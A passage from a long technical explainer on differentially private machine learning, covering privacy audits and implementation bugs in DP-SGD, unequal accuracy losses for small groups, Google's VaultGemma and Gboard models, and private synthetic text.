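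They also doubt that the accuracy gains will carry over to sensitive data, because many tests use "private" images that closely resemble the public ones. For example, CLIP, an image model trained on web data, correctly labelled 96.2% of the pictures in CIFAR-10, a common test, without training on any of them, so success on that test requires hardly any private learning. On one set of medical images, a similar model scored 59.6%, only slightly better than guessing. An updated version of their paper cites later research in which private fine-tuning came close to ordinary training on chest X-rays and other medical data. This is encouraging, but it does not show how much the pretraining helped, because there was no model trained from scratch for comparison.

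### Audits of the guarantee

The proved ε is an upper limit on leakage, and an audit can provide a lower limit. The auditor trains a model many times with and without a chosen record, often a deliberately odd one called a canary, and tries to tell the two kinds of model apart. As in the census, the detection rate can be at most e^ε times the false alarm rate, plus δ. If the auditor detects the canary half the time with 1% false alarms, and δ is negligible, the true ε must be at least ln(0.5/0.01), or about 3.9, so a developer's claim of ε = 2 would be wrong. This kind of audit tests whether the claimed ε holds, whereas the Bureau's simulated attack measured how many people an intruder could identify.

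Brown and colleagues wrote in 2022 that proved limits often overstate the actual leakage. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports that later audits of DP-SGD have come within about 30% of the proved ε under a range of assumptions about the attacker, including some in which the attacker sees only the finished model. A developer who accepts ε = 8, which allows a probability ratio of about 3,000, should not assume that the actual leakage is much lower. But these audits test the worst case, and an ordinary record may leak much less than a canary.

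Modi and colleagues also changed DP-SGD to use the partly trained model to filter out records that look like outliers. The proved ε stayed the same, but the audited ε fell to almost zero with negligible loss of accuracy. Either the new version leaks less than anyone can yet prove, or existing audits can't detect what it leaks. Because the second is possible, a good audit result can't replace the proof.

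### Errors that break the guarantee

The privacy guarantee holds only if the code matches the algorithm analyzed in the proof, including the order of operations. DP-SGD clips each record's gradient before averaging. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) shows that clipping the average instead breaks the guarantee, because one record can then change the average by far more than the noise was designed to hide.

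*Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) describes a subtler version, in which the program divides each gradient by the batch size before clipping it. Suppose the batch has 100 records, C is 1 and one gradient has length 50. The correct procedure clips the gradient to 1 and then divides by 100, so it contributes 0.01 to the average. The faulty procedure divides first, and the result, 0.5, is not clipped because it is below 1. The record then has 50 times the influence that the noise was meant to hide.

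Such errors have reached published software. *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022) audited the official code for a variant of DP-SGD by training 100,000 models on a standard set of handwritten digits and another 100,000 on a slightly different set. The two groups of models were too easy to tell apart for the claimed guarantee to be true.

A more common problem comes from how programs choose batches. The usual proof assumes that each record has an independent chance of entering every batch. Many programs instead shuffle the records and go through them in order, which is faster, but their developers still report the ε for independent sampling. *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (Annamalai, Balle and colleagues, 2024) found that reporting that ε can overstate privacy by up to four times, and by up to ten times with two common variations of shuffling. *Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues,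 2024) presents a practical way to sample independently at large scale, so developers can fix the problem without waiting for a new proof.

Another possible leak comes from the final division. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* that many programs divide by a number that depends on how many records there are. With 101 records instead of 100, the divisor is 1% larger and the noise in the average is 1% smaller. Nobody could notice this from one parameter, but someone who sees thousands can measure the spread of the noise. In audits of single training steps on small datasets, four implementations leaked more than the standard analysis allows.

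Wang and colleagues think the problem can also affect large datasets, but their audits do not show how much a full training run would leak. Dividing by a constant chosen without looking at the data avoids the leak, because the division is then ordinary post-processing. The Bureau did not have this problem because the size of its dataset was already public.

Checking code can find errors that audits of finished models miss. In *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026) run a program on two datasets that differ in one person's data while holding its noisy outputs fixed. If a later step that should depend only on those outputs still changes, confidential data has leaked into it. They tested 12 open-source privacy libraries, including Opacus, Meta's software for DP-SGD, and found 13 violations. This method requires access to the code. The Census Bureau published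 the code for its 2020 system, but people who use a company's model may have to trust the company that its training program was correct.

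## Which groups lose accuracy under private training

Training a model with DP-SGD usually makes it less accurate, and small or unusual groups often lose the most. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (Demelius, Kowald and colleagues, 2025) compared private and ordinary training on six datasets. Private training widened the accuracy gap between two groups in four of them. The two steps that DP-SGD adds to ordinary training, clipping and noise, can each cause unequal losses.

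### How clipping shifts an update towards the majority

Suppose a batch has 90 records from a majority group, each with a gradient of length 1, and 10 from a minority, each with a gradient of length 5. The minority's gradients are longer because the model still makes larger errors on that group's records. If all the gradients point the same way, they add up to 90 + 50 = 140, and the minority contributes 36% of the update. Clipping at a length of 1 doesn't change the majority's gradients but cuts each of the minority's from 5 to 1. The total falls to 100, and the minority's share falls to 10%.

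If all the gradients point the same way, the model still moves in the right direction, and a higher learning rate can make up for the shorter step. The harm is greater when the two groups need different changes to the model. If the majority's gradients affect only one parameter and the minority's only another, the summed gradient is (90, 50) without clipping and (90, 10) with it. The model then improves as fast as before for the majority, but only a fifth as fast for the minority.

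Esipova, Ghomi and colleagues (2022), in *Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment*, tested the two effects of clipping separately. They trained without noise on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with most of the 8s removed. When clipping could change only the length of each update, accuracy was 99.0% on 2s and 93.5% on 8s. When it could change only the direction, accuracy was 96.8% on 2s and 84.1% on 8s. They concluded that changes of direction are the main cause of unequal losses of accuracy. The test supports that conclusion as a comparison of clipping's two effects, but it cannot compare clipping with noise.

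Their analysis builds on work by Tran and colleagues, who divided a group's extra loss at each step into a part from clipping and a part from noise. To a first approximation, the clipping part is

η × gₐ · (g − ḡ)

Here η is the learning rate, gₐ is the group's average gradient, g is the average gradient over all the data, and ḡ is the average of the clipped gradients. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. In the two-parameter example, g is (0.9, 0.5) and ḡ is (0.9, 0.1), so clipping removes (0, 0.4). The minority's average gradient is (0, 5), so the minority loses 5 × 0.4 × η = 2η at each step. The majority loses nothing because its average gradient is (1, 0).

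This formula depends on the length and direction of a group's gradients, so a large group can lose more accuracy than a small one if its data are harder to learn. Demelius and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which this happened.

### Why noise hides rare patterns

DP-SGD adds the same amount of noise to every parameter, however many records that parameter depends on. If the noise in the example has a standard deviation of 5, it is about 6% of the majority's total of 90 but 50% of the minority's total of 10. Census noise likewise distorts a village's count by a larger percentage than a town's.

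Longer training does not solve this, because keeping the same privacy budget over more steps requires more noise in each step. Over 100 steps, the steady signal from a rare pattern grows a hundredfold, while random noise of a fixed size would grow only tenfold. But the noise in each step must be about ten times larger to stay within the budget, so the total noise also grows about a hundredfold.

Noise can also affect groups of equal size differently. In Tran and colleagues' analysis, the extra loss that noise causes for a group is half the squared learning rate, times the variance of the noise, times the curvature of the group's loss. Curvature measures how sharply the loss rises when the parameters shift. People whom the model only just classifies correctly are at particular risk, because a small shift can change their classification. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) cites a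 proof that private training changes fairness less when the model classifies people by a wider margin.

Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, combined these causes for a simple neural network. They proved an upper limit on a group's extra error from noise, which is proportional to

1 / (share of the data × clipping factor × feature-to-noise ratio)

The clipping factor is smaller for groups with longer gradients. The feature-to-noise ratio is the strength of the pattern that identifies a group's records divided by the strength of the privacy noise. If one group makes up 10% of the data and another makes up 50%, and they differ only in size, the limit is five times as high for the smaller group.

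The last factor means that accuracy losses can differ even within one category. When Xu and Chen trained a model on MNIST with ε = 3, most of the digits it got wrong were poorly written. Their proof covers two-layer networks, and they note that larger networks may behave in more complicated ways.

### Results on six datasets

Demelius and colleagues used ε = 5 in their main tests. They first trained each private model with the learning rate, batch size and other settings that worked best for ordinary training. They then tried up to 384 combinations of settings to find the one that gave the private model its best overall accuracy.

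| Task | Groups compared | Did private training widen the accuracy gap? | Effect of tuning for private training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict income | Men and women | Yes | Narrowed the gap |
| Predict bar exam results | Men and women | No | Narrowed the gap |
| Predict re-arrest | Men and women | Yes | Removed the widening |
| Predict employment | People with and without difficulty seeing | No | No improvement |
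| Tell sex from a photograph | People with and without glasses | Yes | No improvement |
| Recognise digits | 2s and 8s, with most 8s removed | Yes | No improvement |

De Oliveira and colleagues had suggested in 2023 that private training need not increase unfairness if developers tune the settings for it. The table supports this for one dataset but not as a general rule. Tuning still seems worthwhile, because it raised overall accuracy on every dataset, and the most accurate private models tended to have smaller gaps. However, each trial run on confidential data leaks some information, which the ε values for these experiments do not include. The Census Bureau avoided this problem by tuning its algorithm on 2010 records.

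The result also depends on the measure. On the employment data, private training widened the gap in AUC but not in accuracy. AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. If a medical model gave every sick patient in a small group a score of 0.4 and every healthy one 0.3, its AUC for the group would be 1, but a hospital that treated only patients with scores above 0.5 would miss all the group's sick patients.

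### The first experiments

The concern dates from *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2019), which tested private training on several kinds of images and text. In one test, a model learned to classify faces by sex from 29,500 photographs of people with lighter skin and 500 of people with darker skin. Private training reduced accuracy more for the darker-skinned faces. In another, a model learned to tell positive tweets from negative ones, using 60,000 in standard American English and 1,000 in African-American English. Private models trained with ε = 3.87 and ε = 8.99 remained almost perfect on the standard American English tweets, but they lost much more accuracy on the African-American English tweets than an ordinary model did.

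The tweet test was artificial, because in 90% of the tweets the researchers had added an emoji that revealed both the dialect and the correct answer. Without the emoji, the private model had not matched the ordinary one after two days of training.

The most detailed test in "Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy" used MNIST with 500 examples of the digit 8 and about 6,000 of each other digit. Ordinary training reached 97% accuracy on 8s and 99% on 2s. Private training, which clips gradients and adds noise, reached 77% on 8s and 98% on 2s with ε = 6.23. Clipping alone or noise alone lowered accuracy on 8s by only four percentage points, to 93%, compared with 20 points for the two together.

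The gradients suggest why. Without clipping, the gradients for the 8s were long enough to outweigh the noise, and without noise, the clipped gradients could still add up over many steps. When the researchers used both, the average gradient for the 8s still had a length of 110 after 60 passes through the data, but the program clipped each record's gradient to a length of 1, close to the size of the noise. Larger batches narrowed the gap but raised ε.

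Smaller groups did not always lose more accuracy. In a test on 60,000 photographs of plants and animals, with ε = 4.67, the private model did much worse on the rarer classes in general but well on reptiles, which were also fairly rare. In a test of word prediction on Reddit posts, the private model was worse for people with vocabularies of 500 to 1,000 words but better for those with very small ones. It tended to predict very common words, which made it more accurate for people who used few others.

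### Hospital records and X-rays

Private training is likely to be used on medical data, where the evidence is mixed. Suriyakumar, Papernot and colleagues (2020), in *Chasing Your Long Tails*, trained models on 21,877 stays in intensive care. A simple model that predicted deaths had an AUC of 0.82 with ordinary training and 0.60 with ε = 3.54. On standard fairness measures, the gaps between ethnic groups did not grow significantly. This is weak evidence of fairness, because a model that is close to guessing has little accuracy left to lose for any group.

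They therefore also estimated how much each training patient's record helped or harmed predictions for other patients. With stronger privacy, Black patients' records did much less to improve predictions for other Black patients. The standard measures did not show this change.

Berrada, De and colleagues (2023) provide the strongest contrary evidence in *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification*. They pretrained a model on 14 million public images and fine-tuned it privately on two sets of chest X-rays. With ε = 8, the private model's AUC was 0.892 on the first set, compared with 0.900 for ordinary fine-tuning. On the second, it was 0.795, compared with 0.811.

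Berrada and colleagues then grouped patients in the second set by combinations of age, sex and race, and averaged the results of 20 training runs. The gaps between groups were not systematically larger with private training. Differences between the private and ordinary models varied more for small groups, but averaged close to zero for groups of all sizes. A similar pattern appeared in the other X-ray set, and in models trained from scratch on smaller datasets from earlier studies.

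Better training probably explains much of the contrast with the 2020 study. Suriyakumar and colleagues had also tested chest X-rays, and their model's AUC fell from 0.84 to 0.51 even with an ε of about 174,000. An ε that large gives almost no formal protection, so privacy itself cannot require such a loss. Berrada and colleagues used much larger batches, tuned the amount of noise, averaged the parameters over training, and avoided a common model component that does not work with DP-SGD.

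Berrada and colleagues show that private training can leave gaps between patient groups about the same, but not that it will do so for every group. An average near zero can hide losses for some small groups, and the researchers say that a minimum group size may be necessary. They measured the gaps by AUC, which can miss errors that depend on a cutoff.

Pretraining may help less when the private data differ more from the public data. Xu and Chen pretrained a model on the ordinary photographs in CIFAR-10, then fine-tuned it privately on rotated ones and tested it on those. Accuracy was 91% with no rotation, 66% at 22.5 degrees and 43% at 45 degrees. Some of this fall may not be due to privacy, since they did not report non-private fine-tuning on the rotated images. But the result suggests that pretraining could help less for a group of patients whose records look unlike anything in the public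 data, even if the average patient benefits.

### Bias in language models

For language models, recent experiments have mostly measured stereotypes rather than accuracy for different groups. In *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?*, Tenorio, Bhaila and Wu (2026) tested VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model that Google trained entirely with DP-SGD at ε = 2. They compared it with two ordinary Gemma models, one the same size and one twice as large.

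In one test, each model chose between two nearly identical sentences, only one of which contained a stereotype. A score of 50 means no preference. VaultGemma scored 58.0, and the ordinary models scored 63.0 and 64.3. On sentences where a pronoun could refer to either of two occupations, VaultGemma scored 50.3 and the others scored 58.8 and 62.1. When grammar alone settled the pronoun's meaning, all three scored about 62.

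Neither kind of training had a clear advantage on other tests. When the models completed sentences, the results varied with the measure. When they predicted income from census records or answered multiple-choice questions, many of their answers were close to random.

Tenorio and colleagues suggest that private training weakens memorised associations between groups and stereotypes. VaultGemma may also have learned less about the world, since it was slightly worse than the ordinary models at telling a sensible sentence from an irrelevant one. Those models also differed from it in size or generation, so privacy may not explain all of the difference in results.

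Private fine-tuning may instead increase stereotyped output. Tenorio and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Srivastava and colleagues in which this happened because examples that contradicted the stereotypes had less influence. This fits the clipping example if the contradicting examples are rare and have large gradients. Neither result shows whether a private language model understands some dialects less well, which was the concern in the tweet experiment.

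### Small groups in synthetic data

Developers can also use private training to produce synthetic data, artificial records that imitate real ones. *Robin Hood and Matthew Effects* (Ganev, Oprisanu and De Cristofaro, 2021) compares three methods. PrivBayes adds noise to tables of counts and draws new records from them. DP-WGAN trains a neural network with DP-SGD to produce realistic records. PATE-GAN trains several networks on separate parts of the data and adds noise to their combined classifications of records as real or artificial.

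In data from the 1994 census, 24% of people earned more than $50,000. As the privacy budget ε shrank, PrivBayes made the two income groups more equal in size, so it overestimated the number of high earners. PATE-GAN made the groups less equal and underestimated that number. DP-WGAN kept the proportions about right unless ε was very small.

Even when a method made small groups larger, models trained on its output usually lost more accuracy for those groups, because the extra records did not accurately describe the groups' members. Differential privacy was not always the cause. When Ganev and colleagues removed 90% of the 8s from MNIST, PATE-GAN produced no 8s even without differential privacy.

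### Must an accurate model memorise rare cases?

Vitaly Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) offers a more basic reason to expect unequal losses. It defines a record's label as memorised if a model predicts that label after training on the record but probably would not have done so otherwise. Memorisation can help with new cases because many datasets contain a large number of rare types, each with only one or two examples. A hospital's records might include one patient with an unusual combination of symptoms. If a similar patient arrives later, a model that ignored the first has no other example on which to base its prediction.

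The developer often cannot tell in advance which rare records are worth memorising. As *SoK* (2023) explains, a useful example from a rare group can look the same during training as a mislabelled one. The model has to memorise both kinds to benefit from the useful examples.

Differential privacy limits this kind of memorisation. Suppose a model would diagnose the second patient correctly with probability 10% if the first patient's record were missing. Adding that record can raise the probability to at most 10% × e^ε if δ is negligible, which is 11% at ε = 0.1 and 27% at ε = 1. If the hospital has three similar patients, the guarantee at ε = 1 weakens to ε = 3 for the three together. The formula then gives a limit above 100%, so privacy no longer rules out a correct diagnosis. The limit is therefore strictest for types of people with only one or two records.

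According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), later experiments with images and text supported Feldman's theory. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) adds that memorising rare cases can help a model handle new combinations of features. Accuracy depends less on memorisation when a dataset has few rare types. Pretraining on public data can also reduce the need for memorisation if those data include similar cases.

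Suriyakumar and colleagues cite a proof by Cummings and colleagues that a useful model cannot be both differentially private and exactly fair. The reason is easiest to see when δ is zero. Any model that private training could produce from one dataset must then also be possible, however unlikely, after a single record changes. Changing records one at a time can turn that dataset into any other, so the model must be possible for every dataset. A method that always produced exactly fair models could therefore produce only models that are fair for every dataset, such as one that gives everybody the same answer.

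This does not rule out approximate fairness, which is compatible with differential privacy.

### Methods for reducing the gap

Developers usually compensate for a group's small size by repeating its records or giving them more weight. In private training, including each minority record five times can give a single person five times as much influence on a training step. The developer must then add five times as much noise for everyone or accept a weaker privacy guarantee for that person, of up to 5ε.

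Other methods change the clipping. One sets a separate limit for each group, which requires the developer to know everyone's group. Another, global scaling, shrinks all gradients by the same factor so that their total keeps its direction. In the example with two parameters, dividing everything by 5 changes the total from (90, 50) to (18, 10), which keeps the proportions. But the minority's total is still 10, the same as after clipping, and the noise is unchanged, so global scaling restores the balance between the groups without strengthening the minority's signal relative to the noise.

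Esipova and colleagues tested these methods and an improved version of global scaling. The improved version adjusts the scale during training and clips any gradients that are still too long. The table gives accuracy at ε = 5.90 for digits and ε = 2.49 for faces. In the digit data, 8s made up about 1% of the examples.

| Training method | 2s | 8s | Faces without glasses | Faces with glasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
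| Ordinary | 98.0% | 84.3% | 95.8% | 89.7% |
| Standard DP-SGD | 89.0% | 26.3% | 86.5% | 74.0% |
| Separate clipping limits | 89.5% | 59.3% | 91.8% | 79.7% |
| Global scaling | 90.6% | 62.0% | 93.1% | 82.5% |
| Adaptive global scaling | 92.0% | 65.5% | 94.2% | 84.5% |

Adaptive global scaling more than doubled accuracy on 8s but still left it 19 points below ordinary training. In later tests, where Demelius and colleagues tuned it and standard DP-SGD separately, it narrowed the accuracy gap on only two of six datasets. It rarely made matters worse, so it is a reasonable option, though it does not reliably narrow the gap.

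Adaptive methods can harm the groups they are meant to help. Zhao, Rehn and colleagues (2025) give an example without noise in *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping*. A program estimates the average of a set of numbers, of which 60% are 0 and 40% are 1. Each number pulls the estimate towards itself in proportion to its distance from the estimate. With 100 numbers and an estimate of 0.4, the zeros pull down with a total force of 60 × 0.4 = 24 and the ones pull up with 40 × 0.6 = 24, so the estimate stays at the correct average.

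If the program then lowers the clipping limit to 0.01, every gradient is clipped to the same size. Zeros make up 60% of the data and ones only 40%, so the estimate moves towards 0. As it gets closer, the gradients for the zeros shrink and the adaptive rule lowers the limit further, until the program is ignoring the ones.

Zhao and colleagues prevent this by setting a minimum for the clipping limit. On MNIST with few 8s and on a set of clothing images, this raised accuracy for the worst class by more than 10 percentage points over adaptive clipping with no minimum, and by five points over a constant limit. The clothing classes were equal in size, so the method can help with classes that are hard to tell apart as well as rare ones.

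*On the Fairness of Privacy Protection* (2025) describes a method that tries to equalise the risk of disclosure across groups instead of accuracy. The paper reports that the method reduced differences in privacy risk, usually without increasing the risk for groups that were already safer. It also slightly lowered overall accuracy and did not remove existing differences in the model's results, so a developer who wants both equal protection and equal accuracy would need another remedy as well.

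### Comparing the causes with the census

Only some of the causes of error in private training also affected the 2020 census.

| Cause | 2020 census | Model trained with DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|
| Noise that is large relative to a small group | Yes | Yes |
| Bias from removing negative numbers | Yes | No, because parameters can be negative |
| Clipping | No direct counterpart | Yes |

Noise is the closest match, but its effect on a model depends on more than the size of a group. A village's population count comes from its own residents, and data on a similar village cannot replace them. A model, however, can learn about a small group from other people's records if the same patterns apply to both, and from public data if it was pretrained on it. This may be why the private model in the 2019 experiments did well on reptiles. The groups most at risk are small and also differ from everyone else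 in ways that matter for the task.

DP-SGD avoids the bias that comes from changing negative counts to zero, but PrivBayes makes this change to its noisy counts before it produces synthetic records. This raises its smallest counts on average, which probably helps explain why it made groups more equal in size. Synthetic data made from noisy counts can therefore have the same bias as the census data.

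Clipping, which limits each record's influence on the model, has no direct counterpart in the census because every resident already has the same influence on a population count. In training, a record has more influence when the model fits it poorly, so clipping most affects people whose records the model does not yet fit well. The resulting error is partly systematic, like the bias from post-processing, so averaging many training runs would not eliminate it.

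The census's designers also had more control over which groups bore the error. The Bureau could allocate more of the privacy-loss budget to tribal areas or to counts by race, and so reduce the noise in those figures. DP-SGD adds noise to parameters, and no set of parameters belongs to one group. Using a separate clipping limit for each group comes closest to the Bureau's method, but it requires group labels that a hospital or company may not have.

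Errors in a model are also harder to correct than errors in the census's noisy measurements. The noise in DP-SGD passes through thousands of training steps, and the effect of clipping depends on confidential gradients, so no simple formula describes a model's errors.

A developer can measure a finished model's accuracy for a group by testing it on members whose correct answers are known. This works well for large groups, but a small group may have too few people to test. If the model is right for 80% of a group's members and the developer tests 50 of them, the standard error is 5.7 percentage points, so a real loss of five points could easily go unnoticed.

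## Language models and synthetic data made with differential privacy

VaultGemma, which Google released in September 2025, is probably still the largest openly available language model trained entirely with differential privacy. It has about one billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models. The differentially private models that people use every day are even smaller and each do one job, such as suggesting the next word on a phone keyboard.

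### How Google trained VaultGemma

Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) describe the training in the technical report *VaultGemma*. Google reused the training data from its Gemma 2 models, about 13 trillion tokens of web pages, code and scientific articles, and cut it into sequences of 1,024 tokens. Each of the 100,000 training steps drew about 518,000 sequences at random. Training therefore processed about 53 trillion tokens, equivalent to roughly four passes through the data.

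The guarantee is ε ≤ 2 with δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, and it relies heavily on the random choice of batches. The noise multiplier σ was only 0.61. If an attacker knew which four batches contained a given sequence, ε would be about 27 under the census's conversion formula.

The δ is also less strict than it looks. Thirteen trillion tokens make about 12.7 billion sequences, so δ is close to one divided by the number of sequences. It should be far smaller. Gaussian noise makes this less dangerous, but a smaller δ would have required reporting a larger ε.

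The unit of privacy is one sequence. In Google's announcement, also called *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) say that if a fact occurs in only one sequence, the model "essentially does not know that fact", but that it can generally supply a fact that many sequences contain. The first claim slightly overstates the protection, since ε = 2 allows one sequence to make an answer up to 7.4 times as likely.

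A document of 10,000 tokens fills about ten sequences, which weakens its guarantee to ε = 20. Some documents appear up to seven times in the training data, and the privacy accounting counts each copy separately. Someone whose address appears on hundreds of web pages gets almost no formal protection. Sinha and McKenna say that a guarantee covering all of a user's text would be better where it is known which text belongs to whom, but this is rarely known for web text.

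Google also tested for memorisation by giving models 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checking whether they continued with the next 50. VaultGemma never did, even when the test allowed 10% of the text to differ. Every ordinary Gemma model reproduced some of its training text. This is good evidence that private training works as intended, though VaultGemma's small size probably helped too, since larger models memorise more.

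### What the privacy cost

The table compares VaultGemma's scores with those of two models trained without differential privacy. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and has 1.5 billion parameters. Gemma 3 1B is about the same size as VaultGemma.

| Test | Guessing | VaultGemma | GPT-2 | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier science questions (ARC-Easy) | 25% | 51.8% | 51.1% | 71.3% |
| Harder science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 25% | 26.5% | 39.8% | 38.3% |
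| Choosing a sensible ending (HellaSwag) | 25% | 39.1% | 47.9% | 61.0% |
| Physical common sense (PIQA) | 50% | 68.0% | 70.5% | 77.4% |
| Social situations (SocialIQA) | 33% | 46.2% | not given | 49.3% |
| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 50% | 62.0% | 61.8% | 68.8% |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0% | 11.2% | 6.0% | 39.8% |

Sinha and McKenna conclude that training with differential privacy now produces models about as useful as non-private models from roughly five years earlier. Judging by GPT-2's release date, the gap is closer to six years, and VaultGemma still scores lower than GPT-2 on three of the six tests reported for both. Gemma 3's newer design may account for part of its lead over VaultGemma.

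The widest gap is in trivia, which depends on remembering specific facts. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) examined this in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*. They had models write encyclopedia articles from a title, used software to split each article into separate claims, and checked the claims against the real Wikipedia page. On science topics, Wikipedia supported 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims and 50.4% of Gemma 3's. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, although those Wikipedia pages postdate its training data.

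On articles about AI, VaultGemma scored 43.2%, Gemma 3 51.9% and GPT-2 27.7%. A previous-generation Gemma model, trained on the same data as VaultGemma but twice its size, scored 49.4%. VaultGemma had therefore learned something about recent subjects, but less than the Gemma models trained without differential privacy. These percentages are approximate because the automatic checker's results often differed from human raters' judgments about whether the source supported a claim.

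### Why private models are small

DP-SGD adds noise to every parameter, so a larger model receives more noise in total, but clipping limits each record's gradient to the same length whatever the model's size. In VaultGemma's training, the noise per parameter in the averaged gradient was about a millionth of the clipping limit. Across a billion parameters, the noise had a total length of about 4% of that limit. With the same σ and a batch of 1,000 sequences, the noise would have been about 19 times as long as the longest possible average gradient.

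Large batches solve this problem but use up computation. Training takes roughly

6 × parameters × tokens processed

arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed amount of computing power can afford a larger batch only by shrinking the model or taking fewer steps. Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to many small training runs, that predict the best compromise. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, worked them out for private training.

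They trained models with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters to fill in missing words, both without noise and with 18 different levels of it. They assumed that noise affects learning only through the ratio of the noise multiplier to the batch size, and measured how the model's error depended on that ratio, the model's size and the number of steps. They then used privacy accounting to find the ratio required for a chosen ε, batch size and dataset. This let them compare thousands of possible training plans without running each one.

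One of their results is for a budget of 10²² operations and a dataset in which 100 million people each contribute one sequence of 512 tokens. The token counts below come from the formula above.

| | With differential privacy | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Best number of parameters | about 100 million | about 10 billion |
| Tokens processed | 17 trillion | 170 billion |
| Tokens per parameter | 170,000 | 17 |

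The private model is a hundredth the size but processes a hundred times more text, and most of the computation goes into averaging out the noise added for privacy. The whole dataset has only 51 billion tokens, so training would use each person's sequence about 330 times.

With the same dataset and ε = 1, McKenna and colleagues found that more computing power hardly reduced the error beyond about 10²⁰ operations, when the best model had 114 million parameters. Further progress would require a larger ε or data from more people. They estimate that the best plan for a private model with a billion parameters might need data from a billion people, an ε of about 10 and 10²³ operations. Even a weak guarantee changes the best way to train a model. At ε = 1,000, which offers no meaningful protection against membership inference, the best ratio of tokens to parameters still behaved more like the ratio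 at ε = 1 than like the one without privacy.

Google adapted this method to plan VaultGemma and predicted the model's final error to within 1%. This is impressive, but it is only one test, on a model slightly larger than the largest in the original experiments. By the formula, training VaultGemma took about 3 × 10²³ operations. Under a common rule for ordinary training, 20 tokens per parameter, the same amount of computation would suit a model with about 50 billion parameters.

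Private fine-tuning has attracted interest partly because it needs far less computation than training a model from scratch with differential privacy. In a June 2026 talk, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, 2026), Google presented the software it had used for VaultGemma as a tool for companies that want to fine-tune Gemma models on their own confidential data.

### Keyboards and other narrow tasks

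Private training has worked best in Gboard, Google's phone keyboard. Its models predict the next word or rank possible corrections, and the early ones trained with differential privacy had only 2.4 to 6.4 million parameters. They used federated learning, in which phones calculated changes to the model from what their owners typed and sent only those changes to Google. Google's servers combined the changes and added noise. The unit of privacy is everything one device contributes, which gives much stronger protection than VaultGemma's unit, a single sequence.

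Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report live tests of these models in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*. In five European countries, the private models correctly predicted users' next words 8% to 12% more often than the older, simpler models they replaced. In the United States, Brazil and India, private models performed about as well as neural networks trained without differential privacy. This is strong evidence that differential privacy can leave performance almost unchanged when the model is tiny, the task is fixed and millions of people contribute data.

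Language models for smaller populations had weaker privacy guarantees rather than lower accuracy. Each training round used at least 6,500 devices and the same noise multiplier, so in a small country the same phones had to take part more often. Brazil had an estimated 16.6 million devices, which contributed to at most three rounds each, and its model's privacy loss (ρ) was 0.45. Portugal had about 830,000 devices, which contributed up to eight times each, and its model's ρ was 1.86. In the census, everyone had the same privacy-loss budget, and small places got larger percentage errors.

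Xu and colleagues point out that all their models have a smaller ρ than the 2020 census, which used 2.63. But the census figure would be about 1.3 under Google's definition, which compares datasets with and without a contribution instead of replacing it. The Portuguese next-word model, with a ρ of 1.86, therefore had a weaker guarantee than the census. Privacy losses also add up across models. A phone in Portugal that helped train both this model and the one that ranks corrections would have a combined ρ of 1.86 + 0.99 = 2.85.

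The privacy guarantees have since improved. *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (Xu and Zhang, 2024) reports that Google had launched more than 30 such models by February 2024, with ε between 0.994 and 13.69 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. The lowest ε was for Brazil and a group of Latin American countries. In Brazil, Google used more than 12,000 devices in each training round and let no device take part more than twice.

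A newer system moves the training to Google's servers. Phones upload encrypted text that only approved programs running in protected hardware can read. In *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), an English model trained this way had a ρ of 0.215 (an ε of about 4.7), compared with 0.641 (about 8.3) for the model in use. Typing speed and the share of words that users changed stayed about the same. Training took three weeks instead of two months.

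The new system also reaches a wider range of people. For a Japanese model, the old system used data from only 24% of the 35.5 million available phones, and it favoured those that were often available or available at unpopular times. The new system used all 17.8 million uploads it received, and each was equally likely to contribute.

Other applications are similarly narrow. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* describes a Google system for learning how people use AI features on their phones (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025). A language model sorts private transcripts into topics, and the system releases only noisy counts. Slides from a 2026 conference, published by USENIX, give ε = 1 per user for discovering the topics. In their example, the system releases "business meeting" but withholds "alien encounter". *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026)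 studies private fine-tuning for a tool that completes programmers' code.

These successes are weak evidence about harder cases. Google chose tasks with huge numbers of contributors and launched the models that passed its tests. It reports results by language and country, not by dialect, age or disability. In the English test, each version of the keyboard went to 3.5 million devices. If speakers of one dialect used 1% of those devices and their typing speed fell by 5%, the average would fall by only 0.05%, which could easily go unnoticed.

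### How to make private synthetic text

One of the two main ways to make private synthetic text is to fine-tune a pretrained model on the real records with DP-SGD and then have it write new ones. A hospital could fine-tune a model on its patients' notes, delete the originals from the project and give researchers 100,000 artificial notes. *DP-RFT* (2026) replaces the usual fine-tuning with a private form of reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good output.

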